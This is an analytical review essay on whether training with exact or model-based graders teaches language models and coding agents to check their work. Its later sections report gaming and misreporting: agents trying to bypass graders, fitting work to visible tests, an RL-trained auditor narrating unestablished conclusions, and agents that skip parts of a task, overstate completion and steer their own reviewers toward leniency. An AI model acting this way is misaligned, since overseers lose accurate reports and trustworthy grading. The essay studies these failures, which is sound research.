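In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined whether models re-check more when they are uncertain. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. A second language model labelled the steps in which the first model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. The main test used DeepSeek-R1's answers to general-knowledge questions from MMLU. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was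 at least 90% from the first step to the last. The labelled steps made up about one in 50 steps in these responses, compared with one in 22 in the others.

The abstract's claim that such turns occur "almost exclusively" where the model's belief shifts a lot is too strong for a difference of roughly two to one. In one response, the probe's confidence in the answer was high from the start, while the model went through all four options three times. In another, R1 was about to give the Python 2 answer to a question on Python 3, then noted the difference, and its answer changed in the text and in the probe's reading at about the same point.

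Boppana and colleagues did not find a reliable link between when a model reconsiders and when its belief shifts. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as in other stretches, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, tended to reconsider before its belief shifted. The results also changed with the number of steps in the window.

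The study therefore supports a weak form of the first condition. R1 re-checks more when it is unsure. But the probe predicts which answer R1 will give, not whether that answer is right, so a confidently wrong model would count as having nothing to reconsider. The test also used R1 rather than R1-Zero, which limits what it shows about exact rewards.

### Planted errors in OLMo-3

Kou and colleagues test the first condition most directly, because they compare a model trained with zero-RL to its own base model. For each problem, they wrote the opening steps of a correct solution, then made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and they recorded whether a word such as "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

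| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well the word "wait" separates wrong steps from right ones. The criterion is how readily the model writes the word, with a lower value meaning more readily. Sensitivity is z(hits) − z(false alarms) and the criterion is −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)], where z(x) converts a rate into a number of standard deviations above or below 50%. A model that wrote "wait" more often after right and wrong steps alike would have a lower criterion and the same sensitivity.

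OLMo-3 became both more likely to write "wait" and better at writing it in the right places. Kou and colleagues had predicted instead that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common. This is probably the best evidence that re-checking can become more useful while an exact grader supplies the reward.

If one step in 20 contains an error, then before training about 11% of the model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, and after training about 13% would. Most would still follow correct steps, so a reader could not take the word as a sign that something was wrong.

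The test also doesn't measure whether the model went on to fix the error, and it covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers planted. Essential AI's experiments suggested that a model's own mistakes are harder for it to fix. The improvement also depends on the model's earlier training. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on example reasoning, the criterion hardly moved in the 7-billion-parameter model and sensitivity rose only from 0.82 to 1.02. In the 32-billion-parameter model, sensitivity fell slightly.

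### What a reward for right answers leaves untrained

An exact grader does not reward a model for detecting errors, so it may never train the model to judge its own work accurately. Yu and colleagues could study this closely because their models were tiny, with 1 million to 16 million parameters, and worked on multiplication and sudoku without natural language. After each step, the model marked the step right or wrong, and it discarded and retried any step it marked wrong. The models first learned to do this from examples that a rule-based checker labelled. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the final answer.

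Yu and colleagues tracked how often a model accepted a wrong step (e₊) and how often it rejected a right one (e₋). Better verification would lower both. Reinforcement learning on multiplication lowered e₋ but raised e₊, meaning the models approved both right and wrong steps more often. Accuracy improved on problems of the length they had trained on but hardly changed on longer ones.

They explain the trade by its effect on the number of steps. If a problem needs n correct steps and each attempt at a step is right with probability μ, a successful solution takes on average

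n / [(1 − μ)e₊ + μ(1 − e₋)]

attempts. Suppose n = 10 and μ = 0.8. With both error rates at 0.3, this comes to about 16 attempts, and the solution is right 36% of the time if the model can make as many attempts as it likes. If e₋ falls to 0.1 and e₊ rises to 0.5, it needs only 12 attempts, but is right 27% of the time. With no limit on attempts the first model is better. With room for a dozen, it would usually run out before finishing. The reward in such a case favours the more careless checker, and the change is easy to learn because a few parameters near the model's output can shift it towards approval.

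In another experiment, Yu and colleagues let the models skip verification by mixing in an equal number of examples in which it was blank, then measured how often the models chose to check. The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's attempts are during training. With the same grader, reinforcement learning made checking frequent at a temperature of 1.25, especially on harder problems, but checking remained rare at 1. A likely reason is that rejecting a step helps only if the next attempt is different, so a model that would repeat itself gains little from checking.

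Researchers have also tried rewarding verification directly. RISE, the method in *Trust, But Verify*, has the model solve a problem, then shows the model its own solution and asks what score the grader would give it. The model earns one reward for a right answer and another for predicting the score correctly. Liu, Liang and colleagues compared RISE with the same training without the second reward, starting from three Qwen2.5 base models and averaging results over five sets of mathematics problems.

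| Model | Answers right, outcome reward only | Answers right, RISE | Verdicts right, before training | Verdicts right, outcome reward only | Verdicts right, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 20.2% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 25.3% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 50.5% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

With the outcome reward alone, the 7B model went from solving 17.5% of problems to 41.7%, but it became slightly worse at judging its own solutions. The smaller models became a little better at judging theirs, from a very low start.

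The detailed results suggest that these models approved nearly everything. If V is the share of verdicts that are right, then

V = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d.

A judge that approves every answer has d = f = 0, so V equals p, the share of answers that are right. The outcome-only 7B model came close to this. It solved 74.5% of MATH-500 and gave the right verdict 75.9% of the time. On Olympiad Bench it solved 36.7% and gave the right verdict 41.6% of the time, which by the formula means d was at most about 8 points higher than f. These results may slightly understate the model's ability to detect errors, because a verdict counted only if it matched the grader's exact score. The grader gave a larger penalty for an answer in the wrong format than for a wrong answer, so a model that recognized an error but chose the wrong penalty got no credit.

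By the same formula, RISE's results are less impressive than its averages suggest. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model gave the right verdict 85.0% of the time but solved only 2.9% of the problems, so calling every answer wrong would have been more accurate. The 7B model's result on MATH-500 is more convincing. It gave the right verdict 83.8% of the time and solved 74.8% of the problems, which implies that d was at least 36 points higher than f. A model of this size could therefore learn to judge answers, but the outcome reward had not taught it to.

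But better judgment barely helped the models solve problems. RISE raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points. When the 7B model used its verdicts to weight a vote among four of its own answers, it gained another 1.9 points over an ordinary majority vote, while the 3B model gained 0.2. An outcome reward may do so little for verification because a much better judge solves only about one more problem in a hundred, so the reward barely reinforces better judgment.

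*S²R* is more favourable to outcome rewards. Its method first fine-tunes a model on a few thousand constructed examples in which it solves a problem, judges the solution, and tries again if the verdict is "incorrect". The examples use the model's own wrong attempts, so it learns to recognize the errors it tends to make. The method then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards either the final answer alone or every attempt and every verdict.

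Before building the examples, the researchers compared two ways of verifying answers with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the model solved the problem again, it approved 91.2% of right answers but caught only 56.7% of wrong ones. When it had to test the answer without solving the problem again, it approved 82.8% of right answers and caught 68.0% of wrong ones. They used the second method for the examples.

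After fine-tuning, rewarding only the final answer led the model to catch and repair more of its errors and to change fewer right answers to wrong ones. Its average accuracy on seven sets of problems rose from 59.3% to 62.4%, slightly more than with a reward for every verdict (62.0%). An outcome reward can therefore improve a model's checking once the model habitually checks its work and acts on the result. In *S²R*, a verdict of "correct" ends the solution, so the model loses its reward if it misses an error. RISE's outcome-only baseline did not require the model to act on its verdicts.

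Yu's models also acted on their verdicts, yet they became more careless. The results may differ because false alarms did more harm to Yu's models, which checked every step and could use up their budget on false alarms, whereas the *S²R* models checked only whole solutions. This is a guess, since the experiments also differ in model size, task and training algorithm.

### How much of the premise survives

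Re-checking is real in a modest sense, since some models react differently to wrong drafts, repair some of their errors, and lose accuracy when someone cuts their re-checking short. OLMo-3 is the strongest case against the universal version of the skip-checking argument, because training with an exact grader led it to revise its work more often and respond more selectively to planted errors. But no one has yet measured how removing the re-checking affects accuracy in OLMo-3 or in another model that had no fine-tuning on example reasoning. For now, the evidence that re-checking responds to errors and the evidence that it raises accuracy come mostly from different models.

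The stronger claim, that rewarding right answers teaches a model to verify its work well, has much less support. In Kang's before-and-after comparison, nearly all of the improvement came from first answers. In RISE, the models rewarded only for right answers approved almost everything they wrote. Checking clearly improved in *S²R*, but the researchers had taught the models to check their work before reinforcement learning.

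The size of the benefit also matters for the conditional version of the argument. If re-checking after an answer adds at most 3.5 points under an exact grader, it adds at most about 1.2 under the weak grader from the earlier example, which had a factor of 0.35. A small length penalty would then make skipping the better policy. Disclosure fares even worse, because a model can report only the errors it detects, and an exact reward for answers did little to improve detection unless the model had already learned to look for errors.

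## Checking by coding and command-line agents graded by tests

The models in those experiments checked their work by writing more text, and a program compared their final answers with known ones. Software agents can check their work by running commands, and their usual grader is a test suite, which runs the finished work on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones.

### Exact about the tests, weaker about the intent

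A test suite is an exact grader of whether a program passes the tests, but it grades whether the program does what the task's author wanted only as well as the author turned that into tests. In one project from *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 large programming projects, an agent had to build a clone of the chat application Slack. Its program passed the automated server tests, but a second agent that opened the application in a browser found that users could not get past the registration window. The benchmark required programs to pass both checks, so the work failed. A developer who trained on the server tests alone would have given it full reward.

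Tests can also miss actions that an agent took but should not have. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined two benchmarks whose graders are programs. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday applications, and in WorkArena they fill in forms on the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich took correct runs, changed each one, and ran them again to see whether the graders detected the change.

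One AppWorld task asks for payment requests to colleagues who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three. Abrich repeated the last one, so one colleague received the same request twice, and the run still passed. The tests match new requests to expected shares by recipient, so the duplicate merges with the original, and no test counts the requests. Across 48 tasks, runs with a repeated last step passed 39 times. In 33 of these the repeat added nothing that AppWorld counts as a change, but in the other six it created a real duplicate. WorkArena has a similar gap. Its grader uses a script in the page to record changes to fields outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the record. When the grader ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

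The same graders were good at detecting missing or wrong work, with no confirmed false acceptances among the omissions and wrong values that Abrich planted. Abrich wrote the changes after reading the graders' source code, so the results show that the gaps exist but give little indication of how often agents run into them. Agents do sometimes send a payment request twice, as happened in 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baselines.

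Three published reinforcement learning methods train on a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner task. They calculate the reward from test results alone, so a duplicate would earn the same maximum reward as the correct run. Abrich points out that training would then neither correct nor encourage the duplicate.

A single test suite can therefore reward one check and not another. Suppose an agent looks through its sent requests before finishing. If it finds that one is missing, it can send it and gain the whole reward. If it finds a duplicate and cancels it, the reward doesn't change, so for training purposes the search was wasted effort. The conditional version of the skip-checking argument fits the second case well, even though most people would call this grader accurate. After Abrich found the gap, adding one test per task type to count the new records was enough to reject all six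 duplicates and accept every correct run.

### Replaying the first complete solution

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* measured how well agents check their work in practice. A finished run doesn't show this directly, because an agent that ends with a correct solution may have got it right immediately or may have found and fixed a mistake. The researchers therefore reconstructed the first solution each agent could have submitted.

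They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Three language models then read each run without knowing its score and marked the command after which the agent first had a complete solution, right or wrong. A majority vote usually settled disagreements. The researchers started a fresh copy of the task's environment, replayed the agent's commands through the marked one, and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result. This worked for 2,498 of the 2,549 runs they tried to replay.

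One task was to complete a proof in the proof-checking program Coq that addition is commutative. The official grader rejected the agent's first complete proof when it was replayed. In the original run, after writing that proof, the agent compiled the file, read the error message, corrected one step and compiled again. The final version passed. The study counts this as a wrong first solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

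Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own check, 51.52% were right. The table shows some of the models and the average of all ten.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Right when own check passed | Final solution right |
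|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| Average of ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

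The strongest models detected a smaller share of their errors than the weakest one did. This is probably because many of a weak model's errors stop the program from running, which almost any check reveals, while a strong model's remaining errors are subtler. Stronger models were better at repair, with rates rising from 24% for the smallest model to about 75% for GPT-5.5. Across the ten models, the repair rate was almost perfectly correlated with final accuracy (0.98), as expected, since fixing a known error takes much the same skill as solving the task.

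The value of a passed check also depends on how often the first solution is right. A passed check raised the probability that the solution was right from 12% to 30% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 49% to 64% for GPT-5.5. The check was informative for both models, but a user who relied on it alone would still accept many wrong solutions.

Even so, accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one, and by at least 14.6 points for every model. In the mathematics experiments by Kang and colleagues, reflection after the first answer added between 1.4 and 3.5 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a mathematics model has usually reasoned at length before it states an answer, while a command-line agent may write a script before running it for the first time. Much of the 25-point gain is therefore probably ordinary debugging. But debugging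 is also self-verification, and it depends on output that the agent could not have produced by thinking harder. This is the best evidence that checking helps agents with tools much more than it helps models that can only reread their own text.

The 61% and 49% also understate what the agents eventually fixed. Multiplying each model's share of wrong first solutions by its detection and repair rates gives an average gain of about 18.5 points, out of a total of 25.4. The study classified only the first round of checks, up to the first repair, so the remaining 7 or so points probably came from errors the agents found in later rounds.

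In other ways the study's criteria are lenient toward the agents. Listing a file to confirm that it exists counts as a check, so the 99.53% figure is easy to reach. A check also counts as revealing an error whenever its output contradicts the task, even if the agent overlooked the contradiction at first. The agents may therefore never have noticed some of the errors they left unrepaired.

Evidence from other systems suggests that agents often overlook such contradictions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling, and the sample includes only failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents use such evidence successfully.

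The labels in the command-line study have weaknesses too. The researchers corrected the labels of 20 runs by hand, and the three models' labels matched the corrected ones 77–87% of the time on whether a solution existed, whether the agent checked it and what the check revealed. All three models placed the first complete solution at exactly the same position in 74% of cases. If the models' vote tends to place it too early, the first solutions look worse than they were and the later gains look larger. A solution counted as right if it passed the benchmark's tests, so some of the missed errors could be reasonable readings of the instructions that the tests rejected.

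### Whether the software prompted the checks

To act as an agent, a language model needs software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the output. Some versions of this software also tell the model to test its work. All ten models in the command-line study used the same software, Terminus-2, whose basic prompt asks for an analysis, a plan and a list of commands at each turn. The prompt does not tell the model to run tests, inspect its files or verify the solution before finishing.

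So the agents apparently chose to check, though some may have been prompted to do so at the end of a run. The three labelling models were told that "confirmation prompts" do not count as checks by themselves, which suggests that the software may ask an agent to confirm that it has finished. An agent that had not planned to check might do so in response, and the study would count that check as voluntary. Running the same models without any such question would settle whether this happens. The researchers acknowledge that other software could change how often and in what way agents check.

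The software that runs a model affects how much work the model does. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt with Terminus-2 and 4.8 million with OpenAI's Codex. Most of those tokens are earlier text that the software sends back to the model at each step, so the difference doesn't measure checking. But a checking rate measured with one piece of software may not hold with another.

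### Visible cases and hidden scores

An agent that tests its program on the examples it has may learn little about how the program will do on others. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Agents had between 4 and 18 hours per task and could test their work on provided cases, but hidden cases determined their official score. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times.

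On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score the final work on both the provided and the hidden cases, it scored 18 points higher on the provided ones. The researchers then gave each model the log of its own run and asked it to predict the hidden score. All fourteen models overestimated it, by 21 points on average. They predicted a gap of only 5.5 points between provided and hidden cases.

The agents did check their work. They estimated their own score during 89% of the runs, and in about half of the runs they mentioned a risk that the work would not generalize. The forecasts for those runs were as overoptimistic as the others. On two tasks that involved reconstructing solid models from drawings or scans, 92% of the final programs from six models compared their result with the input, and these programs had about the same gap as those that did not.

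Cole and colleagues also tested whether telling agents to validate their work would help. They took finished attempts at two tasks and gave an agent one more hour on each. Some agents received a neutral instruction. The others had to compare each change with the existing version on the provided cases, and keep the original if nothing was better. The second group resubmitted the work unchanged 18% of the time, against 3% for the first group, but scored no better (a difference of −0.1 points, 95% interval −1.8 to 1.7). The instruction made the agents more cautious but could not give them new information, because they already had the cases.

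This result counts against the idea that agents do badly mainly because they skip checking. It is weaker evidence about checks in general, since the agents were told to test on the provided cases and not to invent harder ones. An agent that wrote its own unusual inputs might have done better. The experiment also covered only two tasks, and each continuation was a new run that inherited finished work.

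Checks on the provided cases were useful for comparing versions. Choosing whichever of a model's eight attempts scored highest on those cases raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice, about half the gain from a perfect choice. Within a single run, the version that agents submitted scored on average less than 2 points below their best one. For software, choosing by the provided cases recovered only a third of the possible gain, and one attempt in seven passed every check on those cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

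Some of these failures happened because agents fitted their work to the visible cases. When asked for a faster version of a Python interpreter, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter, and judged its progress only on them. Cole and colleagues suggest that some agents may do this because their training rewarded passing visible tests, but they did not test this for any model. Part of their gap arises because the hidden cases differ from the provided ones by design in some tasks. Without the two most extreme of these tasks, the gap is 12 points. They also selected tasks that strong models had found difficult, so the gap on typical software work may be smaller.

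Most SWE-Marathon tasks likewise give the agent visible tests but score it with stricter hidden ones. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and software five times on each task, and none completed as many as 30% of its attempts. They had GPT-5.5 read failed attempts from ten groups of tasks and choose one main cause for each failure. Of the 526 failures it blamed on the agent, it attributed 41.6% to programs that did not work, 31.4% to running out of time, 7.6% to stopping early and 4.0% to poor self-verification.

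Those small shares may understate the problem of skipped or careless checking, because each failure could have only one main cause. Of the 526 failures, 524 also carried a label for weak validation, and Desai and colleagues argue that better local testing could have exposed the faults. That label is not very informative, because an earlier test could have caught nearly any fault that hidden tests catch. The differences between agents are more informative. GPT-5.5 in Codex stopped early in 15% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the highest share of poor self-verification, at 20%. The agents did not know how long they had, which may have led some of them to stop sooner than they needed to.

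Desai and colleagues could not count how often agents quietly fitted their programs to the visible tests, since this may leave no trace in the record. They found open efforts to bypass the grader in the submissions from 10.2% of the 1,300 attempts. None earned any reward, so training on this grader would not have reinforced them, but an ordinary test suite has fewer defences against them.

### Training with tests as the reward

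The agents above had finished training, so their behaviour does not show what a test-based reward teaches. DeepSeek's results help only a little here, because Guo and colleagues did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering and R1-Zero could not run the code it fixed. Among other remedies for the slow tests, they proposed grading attempts in the background while training continued. The finished R1 solved 49.2% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, about seven points more than DeepSeek-V3, which is modest compared with its gains in mathematics.

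The clearest report of checking under a test-based reward is Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes a coding agent that the company trained with the Agentica research team. They trained it from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software problems. The agent could search and edit files and run commands. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selected sample of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The sample included tests that the fix should make pass and tests that should keep passing. After 200 training steps, the agent solved 42% of SWE-bench Verified problems on a single attempt, up from 23%.

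This grader is less exact than checking an answer against a known number. Running only a sample of the tests lets some wrong patches pass, and the five-minute limit, compared with 30 minutes in the official evaluation, can fail a correct patch whose tests run slowly. The developers accepted both problems to speed up training. The time that tests take therefore reduces the quality of the grading as well as the agent's incentive to check.

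Together AI reports that the agent learned to think about edge cases and to look for existing tests that its patch might break. In the company's example, the agent passed its own test for the bug, then wrote a script to try edge cases and ran the project's regression tests, which check that older features still work. These useful checks go beyond the reported bug, and the reward included tests that they might help the patch pass. But Together AI describes the behaviour as a collection of anecdotes and did not measure how often the agent checked before and after training, how many errors the checks found, or how many of those errors the agent repaired.

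The training may have encouraged checking in two ways. The update ignored attempts that ran out of time, steps or space, so an agent was not penalized for spending too long on tests. This also meant that an attempt earned a reward only if the agent chose to submit. Together AI argues that this encourages rigorous testing, since otherwise an agent could be rewarded for a correct patch it had stumbled on without knowing. Agents took more steps and wrote less text per step as training went on, which would fit more frequent testing, but the extra steps could also be searches and edits.

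The training also dropped the penalty for departing from a reference model and the division by response length. Both can affect how long responses become, so if checking did increase, the reward may not have been the only reason. The training was also not zero-RL, although Together AI describes the agent as trained from scratch. It started from Qwen3-32B, a finished reasoning model that had already learned from reasoning traces, so the agent very likely had some habit of checking before its first software problem.

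Other well-known systems offer less evidence about self-checking. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), SWE-RL takes its reward from rules applied to the history of code changes on GitHub, and its developers measured how well the model fixed unfamiliar bugs. Qwen3-Coder learned from running code in 20,000 parallel environments, and its developers reported strong results on SWE-bench Verified. Both results measure whether the model solved the problem, not how often or how well it checked its work.

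One training experiment in the command-line study did measure what happens after the first solution, but it used imitation instead of a reward. A small Qwen3.5 model, the student, worked on a task until it had a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over with an instruction to test the solution, repair any errors and test again. The researchers kept the runs that passed the official grader, removed the instruction from them, and trained the student to imitate only the stronger model's part.

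Accuracy on TerminalBench rose by between 9.7 and 16.9 points for the three students. Part of the improvement came from better first solutions, which gained 5.5 points on average, and the net gain after the first solution rose from 19.7 to 27.0 points. Training the students to imitate the stronger model's work on the whole task scored 4.5 to 8.6 points lower. The method resembles *S²R*, which also trained on the model's own mistakes. The results contrast with Kang's attempt to teach correction by imitation in mathematics, which barely changed how often models repaired an answer. Tools may explain the difference, since an agent that imitates running a test gets a real result, while a model that imitates the words of a correction may get nothing.

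### The habit and its reliability

Software agents clearly have a habit of checking their work, whatever its cause. All ten models in the command-line study did so without an explicit instruction, from a 9-billion-parameter model to the largest commercial ones. But the checks miss almost four in ten wrong solutions, and OWE-Bench suggests that they are weakest on conditions that the agent's own examples don't cover. A reward from tests could produce this combination, because it gives credit only for finding the errors that the tests catch. A lack of skill could also produce it, because it is hard to think of the input that will break one's own program, and an agent with perfect incentives might still fail to do so.

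The developers of these models have not disclosed enough about their training to credit exact rewards with either the habit of checking or its reliability. A model could have learned to run its programs from the many records of programmers doing so in its pretraining data, from examples written by people or stronger models, from a reward based on tests, or from graders that read the transcript and favoured attempts that included a test. Several of these probably contributed. The imitation experiment shows that copying a stronger model can improve checking without any reward for it. The same uncertainty applies to early stopping and to tests that are too easy.

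Comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations because the models differ in all of these respects at once, but an open training run could. Together AI released DeepSWE's data, code and training logs, and its starting model is public, so researchers could replay the first complete solutions of DeepSWE and its starting model and compare their detection and repair rates. Repeating the training with a grader that accepts more wrong patches would then show whether test quality affects how well an agent learns to check.

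## Graders that cannot tell finished work from claimed work

A test suite at least runs the program, but a security review, research summary or essay often has nothing to run, so the grader is usually a model or a person who reads the result. That reader has to decide whether to believe an agent that writes "I reviewed every file". The conditional version of the skip-checking argument should apply most strongly here, because the agent is penalized for a false claim only if the reader investigates.

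### Training with noisier graders

Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, which they had already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, with better and worse graders. They used 462,000 questions and answers from web pages, where the reference answers are unreliable and many are too long for a program to match. One grader was a program that compared the model's answer with a short answer extracted from the reference. The other was a small language model that read the response alongside the full reference solution. Yeo and colleagues also made a smaller set of the 115,000 questions for which a stronger model reached the reference answer in at least one of two attempts.

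| Questions | Grader | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 46.6% | 1.0% | 23.0% | 28.3% |
| Unfiltered | Program | 45.4% | 3.3% | 25.9% | 35.1% |
| Unfiltered | Language model | 47.9% | 3.5% | 26.2% | 40.4% |
| Filtered | Program | 48.6% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 41.4% |
| Filtered | Language model | 47.9% | 3.8% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

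The program did worst on the unfiltered questions, probably because it rejected many good answers that it could not match. After filtering, the two graders gave nearly the same results.

These are all accuracy figures, so they don't measure checking. Noisy labels are also a fairly poor stand-in for the graders in the skip-checking argument, which accept bad work. When a reference answer is wrong, the program rejects right answers and accepts a wrong one only if it happens to match the reference. Its false rejection rate is therefore high and its false acceptance rate low, like the fussy grader in the earlier calculation, which shrinks the reward for repairs but does not penalize disclosure.

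In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues did count a reflection marker, "alternatively", which they used as a sign of switching to another approach. They changed the reward so that a long wrong answer lost fewer points than a short one, hoping to encourage the model to think for longer on hard questions. With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, and "alternatively" became rarer. A penalty for repeated phrases reduced the problem. The grader still judged the answers accurately, but the length bonus rewarded longer responses whether or not they contained more thinking.

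Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, report a clearer failure of model-based grading. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models, each with a hidden behaviour planted in its instructions. At first they scored each investigation separately. One version of the reward measured how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a yes-or-no score on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by narrating conclusions it had not established. Narrating such conclusions is very close to what the skip-checking argument predicts, since the auditor gets credit for an investigation without doing enough of it.

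Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which was harder to game, perhaps because an unsupported conclusion is easier to spot next to a supported one. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. Their auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The judge was still a model, so a grader that cannot run the work can still be useful. But the published scores cover audit quality, false alarms and realism, not how often the auditor rechecked its own conclusions.

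In the extreme case, the model grades itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a 2-billion-parameter chat model to choose a reward from 0 to 9 for each of its own answers, then trained it on those rewards. The results varied widely across the 60 runs, and in one, the model learned to announce "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." The prompts were mostly about the model itself, its feelings and its values, so there was little for it to check. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four purpose-built environments, one of which involved self-evaluation. Both papers are about whether a model finds the flaw in its grading, not how much checking it gives up when it does.

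### DeepSeek's limit on reward models

In the final round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek used general requests and preference-based rewards from a learned grader only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the grader.

They took some care over the grader, a reward model for helpfulness. To build it, they had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to prefer longer ones. DeepSeek-V3 also had to write its own answer to each request before judging. This makes it a better-informed judge, but its judgment is still limited by the quality of its own answer.

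A graph in the supplement by Guo and colleagues shows that, over about 700 steps of a longer run, the reward model's score rose while the model being trained solved fewer programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. The axis for solved problems runs from 28% to 36%, so the fall was at most eight percentage points.

Guo and colleagues present this as reward hacking. It could also be ordinary forgetting, because a model trained on general requests may lose some skill at competitive programming even if the reward model judges those requests perfectly. A better test would compare the reward model's scores with people's opinions of the same responses. The graph also measures only accuracy, so it does not show whether the model checked its work less as the score rose.

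Still, the design of the reward suggests what the incentives were. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning. R1 could therefore find and fix an error in its reasoning without penalty, but if it found an error it could not fix, admitting it in the summary would reveal the error to the grader. By the earlier calculation, we should expect training to discourage such admissions first.

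The 400 steps do not seem to have damaged R1's reasoning. Over the whole 1,700-step round, its score on AIME 2024 went from 78.1% to 79.8%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. Its win rates on two benchmarks of general requests rose more, from 62.1% to 87.6% and from 75.6% to 92.3%. But GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks from the final summary alone, so, like the reward model, it did not see the reasoning.

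### Reviewers that believe the report

Ordinary use of agents provides a different kind of evidence, because users see the unfinished work itself. In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce and extend a published experiment. The model often skipped large parts of the project and didn't mention this in its report. Such reports tend to list at length what the agent did, sometimes with check marks, which implies that nothing is missing. When he asked directly whether the model had completed all the instructions, it usually said immediately that it had not.

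That answer suggests the agents had the information they needed, and that they failed more because they didn't disclose it, or never asked themselves the question, than because they couldn't check. It also suggests an easy way to improve grading, which is to ask agents that question. But if a developer lowered the reward whenever the answer was no, the model would have a reason to answer yes.

Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers shows how a model-based grader might behave in training. A separate copy of the model assesses straightforward work reasonably well if he tells it not to trust the existing write-up. On harder work, the reviewer sometimes believed write-ups that claimed something the agent had not achieved, occasionally even when he had told it which kind of cheating to look for. When agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to gentler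 reviews. Agents also answered reviewers' criticism with excuses, such as calling a missing part future work or saying they had no time when there was no time limit.

He also found that a reviewer's assessment could be poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs that overstated their results looked better. The false acceptance rate in the earlier formula is therefore higher for the outputs that claim the most. If a developer trained on these reviews, the model could gain more by improving the write-up than by checking the work.

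This is one person's account, and he says his use is unusual. He often gives agents very difficult tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, and he expects that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software see much less of this. He has not seen the models tell clear and obviously deliberate lies. He also put the chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%.

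### Files that no agent opened

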